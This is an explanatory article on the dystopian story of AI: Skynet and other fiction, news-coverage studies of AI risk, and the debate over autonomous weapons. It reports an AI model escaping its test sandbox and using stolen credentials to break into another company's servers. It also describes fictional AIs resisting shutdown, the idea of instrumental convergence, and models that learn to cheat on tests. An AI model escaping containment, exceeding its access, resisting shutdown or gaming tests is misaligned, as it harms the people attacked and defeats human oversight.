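# The dystopian narrative of AI: killer robots, the AI arms race and human extinction

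## What the dystopian story about AI says and where it came from

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field of computing that builds machines to do things that require a mind when people do them. The dystopian narrative of AI is a popular, frightening story that novelists, film-makers, journalists and some of the field's own leaders tell about where it leads. In this story, states and companies race one another for power, give machines the right to kill, and finally build a system cleverer than people, which defeats or destroys them.

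Readers often encounter the parts of this story together. In *AI-chefer slog alarm om menneskeheden* ("AI bosses sounded the alarm about humanity"), Andersen (2026) asked readers of the Danish tabloid B.T. whether a "Terminator scenario" was close. The question appeared between a headline about robots under AI control and a picture of how robots at war might look. The same year, Barron's ran the headline "AI 'arms race' risks human extinction, warns top computing expert". *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of writing about AI and extinction, lists the Barron's article among its references.

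### Three claims and three actors

The story contains three claims, and each could be true even if the others are false. One is about killer robots, which is what campaigners call autonomous weapon systems. Once activated, these weapons select and attack targets without further human intervention. They need very little intelligence, and armies could use large numbers of them without endangering humanity's survival.

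The claim about a race for power is that governments and company heads, each afraid that a rival will develop powerful AI first, build faster and check less than they otherwise would. This could be true even if no fighting ever breaks out. The claim about the end of humanity concerns superintelligence, a hypothetical AI system that far exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work. This claim could hold even under a perfect ban on autonomous weapons, because such a system might find other ways to cause human extinction.

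The story also has three actors (states, companies and a superintelligent system), and storytellers switch between them without saying so. States buy weapons and start wars, and companies build most of the advanced AI. Both exist, and courts, voters and treaties can in principle restrain them. The superintelligent system is still hypothetical. A sentence like "AI will kill us" leaves open which of the three does the killing. When an army fires on the advice of software, the army still makes the decision. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) summarises work by Johnson and Verdicchio, who cautioned that debates about AI risk can mistake the autonomy of machines for the autonomy of the people behind the harm.

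### Models, agents and the words for stories

An AI model is a program whose behaviour comes mainly from training on data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. The best-known kind is the large language model, which NatCen (2025), a British research institute, describes as a system that is trained on text and generates language-like responses to prompts. ChatGPT and Claude are examples. An agent is a model that has tools, such as a web browser or a command line, and permission to take many steps towards a goal before anyone checks. Misalignment is a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its developers or users intend. It can arise without ill will. For example, a model rewarded for passing tests may learn to cheat on them.

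In July 2026 an OpenAI model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment in which the company was testing it. It reached the internet and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of another AI company, Hugging Face. Kellman and Bahr (2026), in *James Cameron tried to warn us*, report that 22 July became known as "Skynet Day", after the computer in the Terminator films. Researchers who had long warned of an existential threat felt vindicated, while others saw the break-in as a reason for better defensive engineering. The two groups framed the same event differently. A frame is a choice of emphasis that leads an audience to see an event as a particular kind of problem.

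A narrative is broader than a frame. *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter*, a 2018 Royal Society report produced with the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, draws on literary theory to define a narrative as an ensemble of texts, images, events and objects that together tell a story. Calling the break-in a rebellion frames it, but it becomes part of a narrative when it is placed in a story that runs from the first careless laboratory to the last human survivor.

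A sociotechnical imaginary, the scholar Sheila Jasanoff's term, is even more settled. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) quotes her definition of imaginaries as "collectively held, institutionally stabilized, and publicly performed visions of desirable futures" that people think science and technology can bring about. The dystopian narrative fits this definition awkwardly because nobody desires its ending. It becomes part of an imaginary when institutions organise themselves around a future in which somebody has averted that ending or won the AI arms race.

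### From *R.U.R.* to *WarGames*

Stories about killing machines are older than computers. In Greek legend, a bronze automaton named Talos patrolled the shores of Crete and threw stones at invaders. The Royal Society calls it the first killer robot. Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818) added the idea of a creation that turns on its maker, though the creature is made of flesh. In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), manufactured workers called robots, from the Czech word for forced labour, rise against their masters and slaughter most of humanity.

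In Alan Turing's day, newspapers applied the fear to real computers. They foresaw lost jobs and human extinction, and found a pilot model of Turing's ACE computer "pretty nearly as frightening as the atom bomb", according to a post on the Oxford University Press blog (2018). In the mid-1960s Jack Good, who had broken codes alongside Turing, described an intelligence explosion, the mechanism on which many later warnings rest. A machine good enough at designing machines improves itself, and each improvement helps it make the next, until people are far behind. In *Insidious Imaginaries*, a hostile survey of AI speculation, Grba (2025) traces the idea from Good to the computer scientists Vernor Vinge and Ray Kurzweil. Grba adds that John von Neumann had considered runaway AI in the 1940s and rejected it.

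*2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968) contributed a motive. The ship's computer, HAL 9000, turns on the crew after they discuss switching it off, because it judges that their plan endangers the mission. *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970) added the superpowers, with an American and a Soviet defence computer that together seize the world to end war. *WarGames* (1983) focuses more on how such a computer gets its authority. Officials take missile crews out of the launch chain after some fail to turn their keys in a drill. A teenage hacker then starts what looks like a game, and the computer comes close to launching real missiles before it learns that neither side can win.

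### Skynet

James Cameron's *The Terminator* (1984) and its 1991 sequel put all this into one plot. In the sequel, a company called Cyberdyne Systems supplies computers to the American armed forces, bombers fly without crews, and a bill passes to fund a defence network called Skynet. "Human decisions are removed from strategic defense," the Terminator explains. Skynet goes online on 4 August 1997 and becomes self-aware on 29 August. When its operators panic and try to shut it down, Skynet attacks Russia to provoke a counterstrike on the United States, and three billion people die.

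The films contain the state, the company and the superintelligent system, along with all three claims. In the first film, a character connects the arms race to extinction when he says that Skynet saw everyone as a threat, "not just the ones on the other side". A weapon made for use against an enemy no longer distinguishes the enemy from its owner. The films lack the competition between companies that is prominent in present-day versions, since Cyberdyne has no significant rival.

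American defence officials have since used the film to argue about real weapons, drawing different lessons. In 2016 General Paul Selva, then vice-chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, spoke of a "Terminator conundrum", in which machines can make lethal decisions before people have agreed on any rules for them. Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defence, asked how the United States should respond "if our competitors go to Terminators". Reynolds (2023), in *How science-fiction tropes shape military AI*, worries that talk like Work's makes faster weapons development seem like the way to stay safe. Such talk also draws attention away from duller software that sorts data and helps officers choose targets, which already affects who lives and who dies.

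### From fiction to forecast

James Barrat, a documentary film-maker, retold the story as non-fiction in *Our Final Invention* (2013). The title comes from Good's remark that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make. Barrat warned that companies and defence agencies were competing to build such a machine without knowing how to control it. A year later the physicist Stephen Hawking and three other scientists, including the AI researcher Stuart Russell, wrote that success in creating AI would be the biggest event in human history and might be the last. Elon Musk compared the danger to nuclear weapons. Little of this was new to readers of Good, but the fame of Hawking and Musk moved the subject from the film pages to the news pages.

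ChatGPT, released at the end of 2022, let the public converse with an AI. In 2023 an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and researchers and company heads signed a one-sentence statement that named extinction as a risk. Campaigners against autonomous weapons had already released a film, *Slaughterbots*, in 2017. In 2025 the scenario *AI 2027* set out the whole story with dates.

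Cameron raised the theme again in August 2025, while promoting a book about Hiroshima that he plans to film. GamesRadar's *James Cameron thinks AI "superintelligence" is one of three "existential threats"* quotes him telling Rolling Stone that there is "still a danger of a Terminator-style apocalypse" if people combine AI with weapons, including nuclear ones. He argued that war leaves so little time to decide that only a superintelligence could keep up, though perhaps people will be wise enough to keep a human in the loop, meaning that a person must approve each attack. The Daily Beast's *James Cameron Says AI May Cause 'Terminator-Style' Nuclear Apocalypse* quotes him adding that humans are fallible and that their mistakes have brought the world to the brink before, "So I don't know." He does not oppose the technology itself, and The A.V. Club noted that he sat on the board of Stability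 AI and was teaching himself generative tools. A director's opinion is not evidence about weapons, but it does show how the story has changed, since in this version commanders rushing to decide could cause the catastrophe without a self-aware machine that holds a grudge.

### Western extremes of hope and fear

Kanta Dihal and Stephen Cave, who study how people imagine intelligent machines, have done most to place this story among its neighbours. In a survey of 300 works of fiction and non-fiction, Cave and Dihal (2019), in *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality*, sorted what they found into four hopes, each with a matching fear:

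| Hope | Matching fear |
|---|---|
| Immortality: much longer lives | Inhumanity: losing one's identity |
| Ease: a life free of work | Obsolescence: becoming redundant |
| Gratification: AI fulfils desires | Alienation: people become redundant to each other |
| Dominance: power over others | Uprising: AI turns against its makers |

The columns differ in control over AI. The bottom row summarizes the dystopian narrative and helps to explain why the arms race and extinction so often appear together. Anyone who wants AI as a means of power over others has reason to make it powerful, and so has the most to lose if control fails.

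The Royal Society report, which draws on four workshops with more than 150 experts, found that popular portrayals in the English-speaking West tend to be either exaggeratedly optimistic or melodramatically pessimistic. It also found a strong preference for human-shaped machines, partly because films need actors. Other cultures have their own visions of intelligent machines, but *Imagining AI* (Cave and Dihal, 2023), which collects them, describes Hollywood's as dominant well beyond the English-speaking world. *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (Kelley, Yang and colleagues, 2021) reports a July 2019 survey that asked 10,005 people in eight countries what feelings the phrase "artificial intelligence" brought to mind. Worry appeared in about three answers in ten in Australia, Canada, the United States and France, compared with 9% in India and 11% in Nigeria. Across the sample, 40% said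 they had learned about AI from films or television, and some answered the question about feelings with "Skynet" or "Terminator". The survey used online panels and took place three years before ChatGPT was released.

*Why They Disagree* (2025), which maps the arguments people give about AI risk, records two speakers who hold that a century of fiction about robot takeovers has taught the public to see takeover as the logical next step. They may well be right, but the origin of a belief does not determine whether it is true. Good's argument about self-improving machines has to be judged on its merits, separately from fiction such as Čapek's.

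### Other dark stories, and a bright one

People also fear AI because of biased decisions in policing or lending, mass surveillance and lost jobs. In those accounts, an employer, a bank or a police force does the harm, and investigators can look for evidence of it now. The result is injustice or poverty rather than extinction. Accelerationists tell a hopeful story in which faster AI development brings abundance and regulation is the main danger.

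Oldenburg and Papyshev compared three camps in the debate about AI by reading one manifesto from each. They chose *The Problem* (2025), by the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), for the extinction warnings; the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) for acceleration; and the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR)'s 2022 research philosophy for present harms. They asked what future each text describes, whose interests and values come first, what role science plays, and how far people can change course.

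MIRI writes that a misaligned superintelligence would "disempower and wipe out humanity", on purpose or as a side effect, and wants a global off switch for its development. Andreessen holds that more technology can solve any material problem, and associates people who worry about AI with Frankenstein and the Terminator. DAIR wants researchers to start from the needs of marginalised communities, pay participants, and treat refusing to build something as a respectable choice.

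Oldenburg and Papyshev conclude that all three texts are deterministic because each presents the future as fixed unless people adopt its remedy. That stretches the word, since a warning that disaster will follow unless governments act is conditional, and people publish such warnings because they think governments can act. The finding about how far each text narrows the choice of remedy is more useful. A close reading of three texts, picked for their prominence, can establish what they contain, but it does not show that they affected policy. Oldenburg and Papyshev acknowledge that they do not explain how such ideas reach policymakers.

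Their account of MIRI's text includes an AI arms race and human extinction but no robot soldiers. Specialists who warn of extinction share those two claims with the popular story, but their argument doesn't depend on killer robots, which is one reason they object to how films portray AI.

### Is it like *The Terminator*?

Many of those specialists don't want their concerns associated with the film. On a podcast in 2021, the journalist Kelsey Piper, who takes the risk seriously, said the idea of robots with guns that hate humanity was ridiculous and that such science fiction had damaged work on the subject. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, complained in 2018 about journalists who put a picture of the Terminator on every article, and said that nobody sensible thinks computers will spontaneously come to wish people harm.

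skluug, a pseudonymous writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, replies that the critics have misremembered the plot. Skynet does not hate anyone. It fights back when its operators try to switch it off, which is close to what specialists call instrumental convergence: systems with very different goals would all have reason to stay running and remove obstacles, since a system that someone has switched off achieves nothing. HAL behaves the same way. On skluug's view the film gets the two essential premises right, that people may build something more powerful than themselves and that it may not share their goals. The time travel is silly and beside the point. Where the film errs, it errs on the mild side, because its humans get something like a fair fight.

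skluug has the stronger argument about motive, but the comparison with Skynet is less helpful for showing what the danger would look like. A reader who expects metal skeletons will not be watching for a software agent with stolen passwords or a target list on an officer's screen. skluug also concedes that some researchers expect failures quite unlike Skynet's sudden attack.

Piper also worried that the film would make people harder to persuade, because those who think of it will laugh. skluug answers that denying the likeness and then describing machines exterminating humanity only confuses an audience, and is not quite honest. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), the nearest evidence on this question, tested messages about AI risk on 1,063 people. Existential risk was the weakest theme in every demographic group, while jobs and children were the most mobilising. Because the test compared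 themes rather than films, it doesn't show whether mentioning Skynet would weaken or strengthen the extinction message.

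## How much news coverage tells this story

Researchers who have counted articles find that human extinction comes up in a small minority of AI news, although headlines like the ones in B.T. and Barron's can give the impression that most AI news is about doom. The size of that minority depends heavily on what the researchers chose to count. In several samples, favourable coverage outweighs unfavourable coverage.

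### How researchers count

Researchers measure this coverage with content analysis. They collect articles, define categories, and assign each article to the categories that fit. At least two people label some of the same articles separately to test whether the definitions are clear enough for different readers to apply in the same way. Researchers often measure agreement between these readers with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when agreement is perfect and about 0 when it is no better than chance.

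Tens of thousands of articles are too many to read this way, so recent studies use a large language model to label most of them. To check the model, researchers label a sample by hand and compare their labels with the model's. Precision is the share of the articles the model put in a category that belong there. Recall is the share of the articles belonging in the category that the model found. The F1 score combines the two (twice their product, divided by their sum) and is low if either one is low.

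Suppose a model flags 100 articles as being about extinction. Of these, 65 are, and the model misses another 28. Its precision is 0.65, its recall 0.70 and its F1 score 0.67, which is mediocre. But its count of 100 is close to the true number, 93. A model can be unreliable about individual articles and still get the total roughly right if its false alarms and misses are similar in number.

Older automatic methods use word lists to score the tone of an article. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) describes a tool that rates an article's first five sentences from -1 to 1 and treats anything below -0.1 as negative. A tone score can't distinguish fear of extinction from anger about fake photographs, so a rise in negative coverage doesn't by itself show that predictions of doom have become more common in the news.

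### Existential risk in 42,853 articles

The most direct count is by Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*. They searched GDELT, a database of world news, for English-language articles that contained any of 41 AI-related terms and appeared between January 2022 and October 2024. After narrowing the results to national outlets with a rating for political bias, they had 163,314 links and managed to download 42,853 articles from 27 countries. GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, picked out the articles that described effects of AI and summarised the harmful ones. It found at least one negative impact in 16,312 articles, which the researchers used as the base for their percentages:

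| Category of risk | Share of articles reporting harm |
|---|---|
| Societal (jobs, the economy, political deception) | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related (privacy, discrimination) | 32.9% |
| Cognitive (over-reliance, mental health) | 14.2% |
| Content safety (abusive or dangerous material) | 8.3% |
| Existential | 7.2% |
| Environmental | 1.9% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because one article can report several kinds of harm. The existential category covers extinction, AI that works against human interests, and loss of control that ends in war or the launch of nuclear weapons.

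The exact figure of 7.24% comes to about 1,180 articles, or 2.8% of all 42,853. Some of the 42,853 may mention AI only in passing, but among the 32,439 in which GPT-4o found any effect of AI, good or bad, the share is still 3.6%. An article that tells the whole dystopian story has to include its ending, so the whole story can't be more common than this, aside from classification errors.

GPT-4o made considerable labelling errors. Two of the researchers labelled 1,060 impacts by hand and agreed almost perfectly, with an alpha of 0.97. GPT-4o's labels matched theirs with an average F1 score of only 0.60, so the researchers reported just the six categories in which its recall was at least 0.70. Precision in some of these was in the low to mid sixties percent. On review, the researchers judged 14.6% of the model's labels plainly wrong and most of its other disagreements with their own labels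 defensible. Even if the model had missed half the articles about existential risk, their true share of the sample would still be under 6%.

The missing articles are a bigger worry. Allaham and colleagues could not retrieve the articles behind almost three-quarters of their links, mainly because of paywalls and dead pages. Nobody knows whether coverage in the subscription newspapers they missed was more or less alarming than on the free sites. The sample also excludes articles published in other languages or after October 2024.

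Regional differences within the sample were small. Existential risk appeared in 9.0% of European articles that reported harm. The share was similar in the Middle East and lowest in Africa.

### A broader category and a partisan difference

Later in 2025 the same three researchers published a second count, from the same database and months, that seems to contradict the first. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) included six countries and 12,385 articles reporting harm. This time the researchers took their categories from the MIT AI Risk Repository, which merges 56 earlier lists of risks. The category "AI system safety, failures and limitations" covered 20.0% of the American articles and 21.4% of the Israeli ones. The classification was also better than in the first count, with an average F1 score of 0.90 on 300 hand-labelled impacts.

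The two studies sampled much of the same news, and most of the gap between 7% and 20% comes from how broadly the researchers defined their categories. The 20% figure includes warnings about the end of humankind, but also complaints that ChatGPT's guardrails break easily. The 7% figure is the better guide to how often journalists raise existential danger.

In the second study's American sample, safety stories in left-leaning outlets tended to be about unreliable or poorly guarded systems, while those in right-leaning outlets concentrated on mass harm, loss of control and extinction. In the 27-country count, existential risk also appeared more often in right-leaning outlets, in 9.1% of their articles reporting harm, compared with 6.8% for left-leaning outlets.

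That is a modest difference, and extinction was not the main worry on either side. In the six-country study, right-leaning American outlets wrote most about malicious use of AI, which appeared in 43.1% of their articles. Many of these concerned governments or companies using AI to push left-wing views. Discrimination came next, at 36.1%, and often meant bias against conservatives. Left-leaning outlets wrote most about socioeconomic and environmental harm (36.7%) and malicious use (36.2%), including the spread of far-right material. Right-leaning outlets published only about 460 of the 7,893 American articles, so a few prolific outlets could have shaped their figures.

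### Caution in North American news

An article can warn readers about AI without mentioning extinction. In *The Many Morals of AI*, Piper and Pearman (2026) studied the moral, or implied lesson, of articles published from January 2022 to September 2024 by 12 large English-language outlets in North America, China, India and the Middle East. They used two language models to state each article's moral in a sentence and reduce it to keywords. Of the 12,924 articles, 8,924 were about AI. The other 4,000, included for comparison, had turned up in the same search but were mainly about something else.

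North American AI stories had unusually many morals about scepticism, risk, exploitation, greed and bias, and unusually few about progress and cooperation. North American articles were 15.1 percentage points more likely than articles from the other regions to have a cautionary moral. The gap shrank to 5.0 points after Piper and Pearman adjusted for whether each article's overall tone was positive, neutral or negative. They conclude that most of the gap reflects general negativity in North American news rather than a special fear of AI.

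The adjustment alone is weak support for that conclusion. Warnings about AI often make an article's tone negative, so adjusting for tone removes part of the difference they set out to explain. The comparison articles are a better test. North American coverage was more negative than coverage in the other three regions, both about AI and about other subjects, but it was somewhat less negative about AI. They estimate that 33.1% of North American articles about AI were negative, compared with 40.8% of the region's articles about other subjects. In the other three regions, the figures were 12.8% to 14.7% for AI and 14.9% to 24.5% for other subjects.

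Human raters found most of the keywords at least moderately relevant (96% for one model and 82% for the other), but the two models' lists of the most common keywords matched only loosely. The cautionary category is also so broad that it includes stories unrelated to killer robots, such as one about a company that trained its model on stolen novels.

### Whom journalists quote

*Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) fills part of the gap that paywalls left. It covers 208 articles about AI in the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal from July 2021 to June 2022. Three graduate students coded the articles by hand, with agreement generally above 0.80. Benefits were more prominent in 46% of the articles and costs in 37%. The most common complaint, in 53%, was that AI did not work well enough. Only a few articles mentioned a threat to humanity's existence,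 and five mentioned mass job losses.

That year ended months before ChatGPT's release, so it serves as a baseline from a quieter time. It still fits the longer record. Opgenhaffen and co-authors found that New York Times and Washington Post coverage of AI and automation was more optimistic than pessimistic between 1985 and 2020. *Method, Mind, and Morality* cites Fast and Horvitz's earlier analysis of 30 years of the New York Times, which found that concern about losing control of AI grew alongside hope for its benefits in areas such as healthcare.

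In the sample of Vicsek and colleagues, an article's tone correlated with whom the journalist cited. Journalists cited people from companies in 155 of the 208 articles and activists in eight. When everyone cited had a stake in the AI product under discussion, 71% of the articles stressed benefits, compared with 12% when no one cited had such a stake. Articles that cited politicians or officials mostly stressed drawbacks. The sources may not cause the difference, since a journalist writing about a scandal will look for critics, and one covering a product launch will call the company.

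Business voices remained prominent in 2026. *Perceptions of AI* (Sanchis, 2026) analysed 6,006 articles from January to June for CARMA, which measures media coverage for public-relations clients. Chief executives made up 30% of commentators and other senior executives another 25%, compared with 14% for academics and 3% for NGOs and think tanks. The report's summary puts chief executives at "almost half", without explaining the difference. Articles that included chief executives were the most positive.

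News stories that quote industry can still include the dystopian narrative, however, because some of the best-known people who warn about AI also sell it. Elon Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic received three-quarters of the attention given to the ten most-covered company heads. Musk has compared AI to nuclear weapons, and Sanchis lists warnings of catastrophic risk among the reasons Amodei became prominent.

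João Magalhães and Rik Smit read AI coverage from June 2020 to September 2023 in the New York Times, the Dutch De Volkskrant and the Brazilian Folha de S.Paulo. According to the University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama*, they found that the coverage repeatedly assumed AI's impact is unavoidable, although nobody knows how it will turn out. All three papers compared AI to nuclear weapons or climate change. Magalhães and Smit call this "mediated technological drama", in which governments, companies, experts and citizens struggle over AI and journalists take part in the drama they report. Magalhães argues that by treating AI as inevitable, journalists have served the interests of big technology companies and left too little room for people who want to resist it.

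The paper describes how newspapers tell the story, not how often they tell it. But it suggests that category counts can miss some of this coverage, because an article can convey that nobody controls events without including a sentence about extinction for a classifier to find.

### From killer robots to the race

In *Contending Frames*, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University tracked four frames in articles about AI published before ChatGPT appeared. The killer-robots frame peaked in 2015, when it was almost as common as the frame of competition between countries. It then fell to last place among the four, while outlets for general audiences converged on the competition frame. CSET also found that more than 95% of the articles used none of the four frames, and that many were plain financial reporting.

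The 2015 peak coincided with an open letter, published on 28 July, in which AI and robotics researchers called for a ban on autonomous weapons. Musk and Stephen Hawking were among the signatories. In *Media Coverage on Killer Robots*, a list he compiled as an intern at Human Rights Watch, Pattillo (2015) counted 1,821 articles about the call by 25 August. A burst like that can raise a subject's share of coverage for a whole year without any lasting change in what journalists find important.

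Race language had more regular sources. CSET's *Mainframes* examined how people in the news framed AI as a competition. It found that the Americans who most often used this frame to urge action came from the technology industry, the Senate and the Department of Defense.

By the first half of 2026 the race had become one of the main stories about AI. Of the 16 narratives Sanchis tracked, "AI arms race" ranked fourth, behind AI as a productivity miracle, AI in need of guardrails and AI as a trusted partner. "AI as an existential threat" and "AI is out of control" ranked lower. The arms-race label covered chips, data centres and government investment as well as defence contracts.

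Coverage of military AI rose sharply after conflict broke out between the United States and Iran, and stayed high. But autonomous weapons made up only 6% of the coverage of AI's role in defence, compared with 12% for other military applications and 41% for national security and strategic competition combined. Across all AI coverage, negative articles rose from 13% in 2025 to 28%, and positive ones fell from 57% to 47%. Sanchis attributes the change to several causes, including warfare, cybercrime, lawsuits, misinformation and jobs. These figures call for more caution than the academic ones, because the company sells advice on reputation and gives no error rates for how it sorts articles. They also stop at the end of June, just before the break-in at Hugging Face that led to talk of "Skynet Day".

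The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* tracks reports of harm more continuously. It collects news of AI incidents, in which harm has occurred, and hazards, in which harm could plausibly follow. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts the reports into 14 themes and finds that the share of coverage has grown for some, fluctuated for others and declined for the rest. The themes it highlights are synthetic media, child safety, cyberattacks, privacy and health, which are closer to everyday harm than to human extinction. In early December 2026, the monitor listed about 19,500 incidents and hazards. They seemed to be attracting more attention than before, but their share of all AI news had fallen.

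A program assigns the monitor's labels, and some are odd. On 1 December it applied the hazard label to a former OpenAI researcher's forecast that superintelligent AI could wipe out up to $500 trillion in asset values. The same day it applied the incident label, with "realized harm", to a test in which OpenAI models broke into a simulated network. The monitor's total therefore includes some predictions and at least one test, as well as things that have gone wrong.

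### Small shares and strong impressions

The share of articles that mention extinction doesn't measure how many people see the idea or remember it. Allaham and colleagues counted a front-page story about the end of humanity the same as a long business article with one sentence of concern near the end. Placement, pictures, headlines and sharing on social media all affect what reaches readers, and many people read only the headline. Most of the counts above leave these factors out.

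The number of articles matters as well as their share. If the articles that could not be downloaded resembled the rest, 2.8% of the 163,314 links would be about 4,500 articles on existential risk, or more than four a day for nearly three years. A reader looking for such articles could find a new one every day, even though more than 95% of the coverage was about something else.

Vivid material may also stay with people longer. In a University of Delaware master's thesis that combined a content analysis with an experiment, Obozintsev concluded that threatening computers and killer robots in entertainment resonate with audiences and give them a basis for understanding AI. If so, someone who has seen *The Terminator* may connect a report about chip exports or a Pentagon contract with Skynet, even if the journalist never mentioned it. Only research on audiences can test for that connection, because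 a count of what journalists wrote would not record it.

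## What counts as a killer robot

The "killer robots" that diplomats discuss include guns that the US Navy began fitting to its ships in 1980. These guns look nothing like the robot soldiers in the Terminator films, but they count as killer robots because they pick their own targets.

### The American and Red Cross definitions

The US armed forces define an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator", according to a 2024 US paper for the UN secretary-general. To engage a target is to attack it. A weapon still counts if an operator is watching and could override it. The Pentagon wrote the definition after surveying its existing weapons, and meant it to fit two that protect warships: Aegis, which tracks incoming threats and launches missiles at them, and Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that fires at any that get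 past the missiles.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the guardian of the Geneva Conventions, defined autonomous weapons in a 2021 position. After a person activates such a weapon, it strikes when its sensors detect something that fits a general target profile, such as the shape or heat of a type of vehicle. The user therefore does not choose or know exactly what the weapon will hit, or when and where.

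The two definitions cover mostly the same weapons, but the American one describes what the machine can do, and the ICRC's emphasizes what the user doesn't know. They also lead to different rules. Pentagon policy calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment", which vary with the weapon and the situation, while the ICRC wants a treaty with fixed limits.

Governments have not agreed on a legal definition. A UN Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) has worked for years on lethal autonomous weapons systems, or LAWS. Its December 2025 draft, *Rolling text* (2025), covers weapons that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator intervening in those tasks, even if a person set the target's parameters in advance. Three months earlier, the chair's version had only "select and engage", and Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* lists the word "identify" among the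 most debated issues of that session. Adding "identify" can narrow the description, since a device that explodes under any footstep arguably does not identify its target.

### How much control a person keeps

With a human in the loop, a person must approve each attack. With a human on the loop, the weapon attacks by itself unless a supervisor stops it. With a human out of the loop, nobody approves the attack or can stop it. The American definition covers weapons with a human on or out of the loop. Many weapons can switch between modes.

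A supervisor's veto is only useful if there is time to use it. An anti-ship missile flying at about the speed of sound covers its last ten kilometres in half a minute, and a crew facing several at once may have little choice but to rely on the gun's automatic targeting.

The American paper distinguishes control over a weapon from judgment about the use of force. An operator who reflexively presses a button to approve each recommended strike has full control but exercises almost no judgment. Automation can also improve judgment by freeing an operator from routine tasks. For these reasons, the United States avoids the campaigners' phrase "meaningful human control". The distinction is sound, but it also weakens the case for human approval as a safeguard, because an army can keep a person in the loop and still leave the real decision to software.

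### Five hard cases

| Case | What a person decides | Autonomous weapon? |
|---|---|---|
| Landmine | Where to lay it | Yes for the ICRC; Pentagon policy leaves mines out |
| Ship's automatic gun | When to switch it on | Yes |
| Loitering munition that homes on radar | Which area to search and which signals to look for | Yes |
| Drone with terminal guidance | Which target to hit | No, unless it can choose another |
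| Software that recommends targets | Whether to attack | No, because it fires nothing |

A landmine fits the American wording fairly well, since it explodes when someone steps on it, without a person deciding to attack. But the Pentagon's directive excludes mines by name. The ICRC calls them rudimentary autonomous weapons, and their record of killing civilians long after a war is one reason it worries about newer autonomous weapons.

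A loitering munition is a drone that circles until it finds a target to crash into. Israel's Harpy, which dates from the late twentieth century, detects radar signals and dives on their source. The crew that launches it knows that it will hit a radar and roughly where, but not which one.

Terminal guidance is harder to classify. Usually a pilot picks out a tank and software steers the drone over the last stretch, often because jamming has cut the radio link. The weapon is not autonomous, because a person has chosen the target. In September 2026 the expert group's chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, clarified two points, according to an automatic United Nations transcript. He said a weapon is autonomous if the system decides what to attack within a category of targets, but not if soldiers have picked out a particular formation themselves. He also said the classification depends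 on what a system is capable of, whatever its designers intended it for. A drone sold for terminal guidance would therefore count as autonomous if its software could also hunt for targets, which an inspector could not tell by looking at the outside of the drone.

Software that only recommends targets is a decision-support system and falls outside all three definitions. But if officers accept its suggestions without checking them, the result for the people targeted may be the same as with a killer robot.

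None of these cases involves a humanoid body, and a walking robot whose gun a soldier fired by remote control would not qualify. An autonomous weapon does not need general intelligence either, and the American paper notes that it need not contain AI at all. The paper compares the sophistication of the weapon's software to the fuel in a rocket, because what matters legally is how people use the weapon.

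### The case for a ban

The main proposals for a ban on killer robots would still allow Phalanx. Most of the talks have followed a two-tier approach, in which states would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. The ICRC (2026) wants to prohibit those designed or used to target people directly, and to restrict the others to attacking objects that are military by nature, such as tanks. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) also asks for a ban on anti-personnel systems. Campaigners support these demands with claims about civilians, accountability, dignity and proliferation.

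Soldiers must not attack civilians, or enemies who are surrendering or too badly wounded to fight. Campaigners doubt that software can recognise these people. Edwards (2026) reports in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* that Human Rights Watch has warned that autonomous weapons could misidentify targets and discriminate against vulnerable groups. The United States replies that the law binds people, so a commander must not send a machine where it is likely to do unlawful harm, whatever the machine can recognise. It adds that better sensors and more accurate aim could spare civilians whom a "dumb" weapon would kill.

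Most of the benefits it lists are also available to an army that has a person approve each strike. Shooting down missiles is the main exception, and the leading proposals allow that. But if technical progress led machines to make fewer mistakes than soldiers, the claim about civilians would become an argument for using them.

The accountability argument is that no one can punish a machine. "The commander remains accountable," the ICRC's legal adviser Georgia Hinds said in NPR's *Killer robots* (2026), but "you cannot hold a machine accountable". The United States sees no gap, because states and individuals stay responsible for the weapons they use, and automatic logs could make investigations easier. That reasoning covers a reckless commander, but it is less convincing for one who took reasonable care and could not have foreseen the strike, because war crimes generally require intent or knowledge.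 Ordinary weapons also go wrong, and not every misfire sends someone to prison. The December 2025 draft includes a rule against using weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit, which would close much of the gap without banning every autonomous weapon.

The objection from dignity doesn't depend on error rates. Hinds said that letting an algorithm determine who lives and dies crosses a "moral red line", and that better technology could not fix this. A sceptic can answer that being killed by a shell is no more dignified than being killed by a drone, and that the victims would have preferred the more accurate weapon. The American paper similarly argues that developing a technology that protects civilians is likely to be more ethical than refraining. Defenders of the red line can reply that somebody decided to fire the shell at that place for a reason, whereas an autonomous weapon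 kills a person for matching a profile, without anyone considering that person's case. People who judge weapons only by the number of deaths will not accept this reply. For those who do, it supports banning weapons that target people but has little bearing on guns that shoot at missiles.

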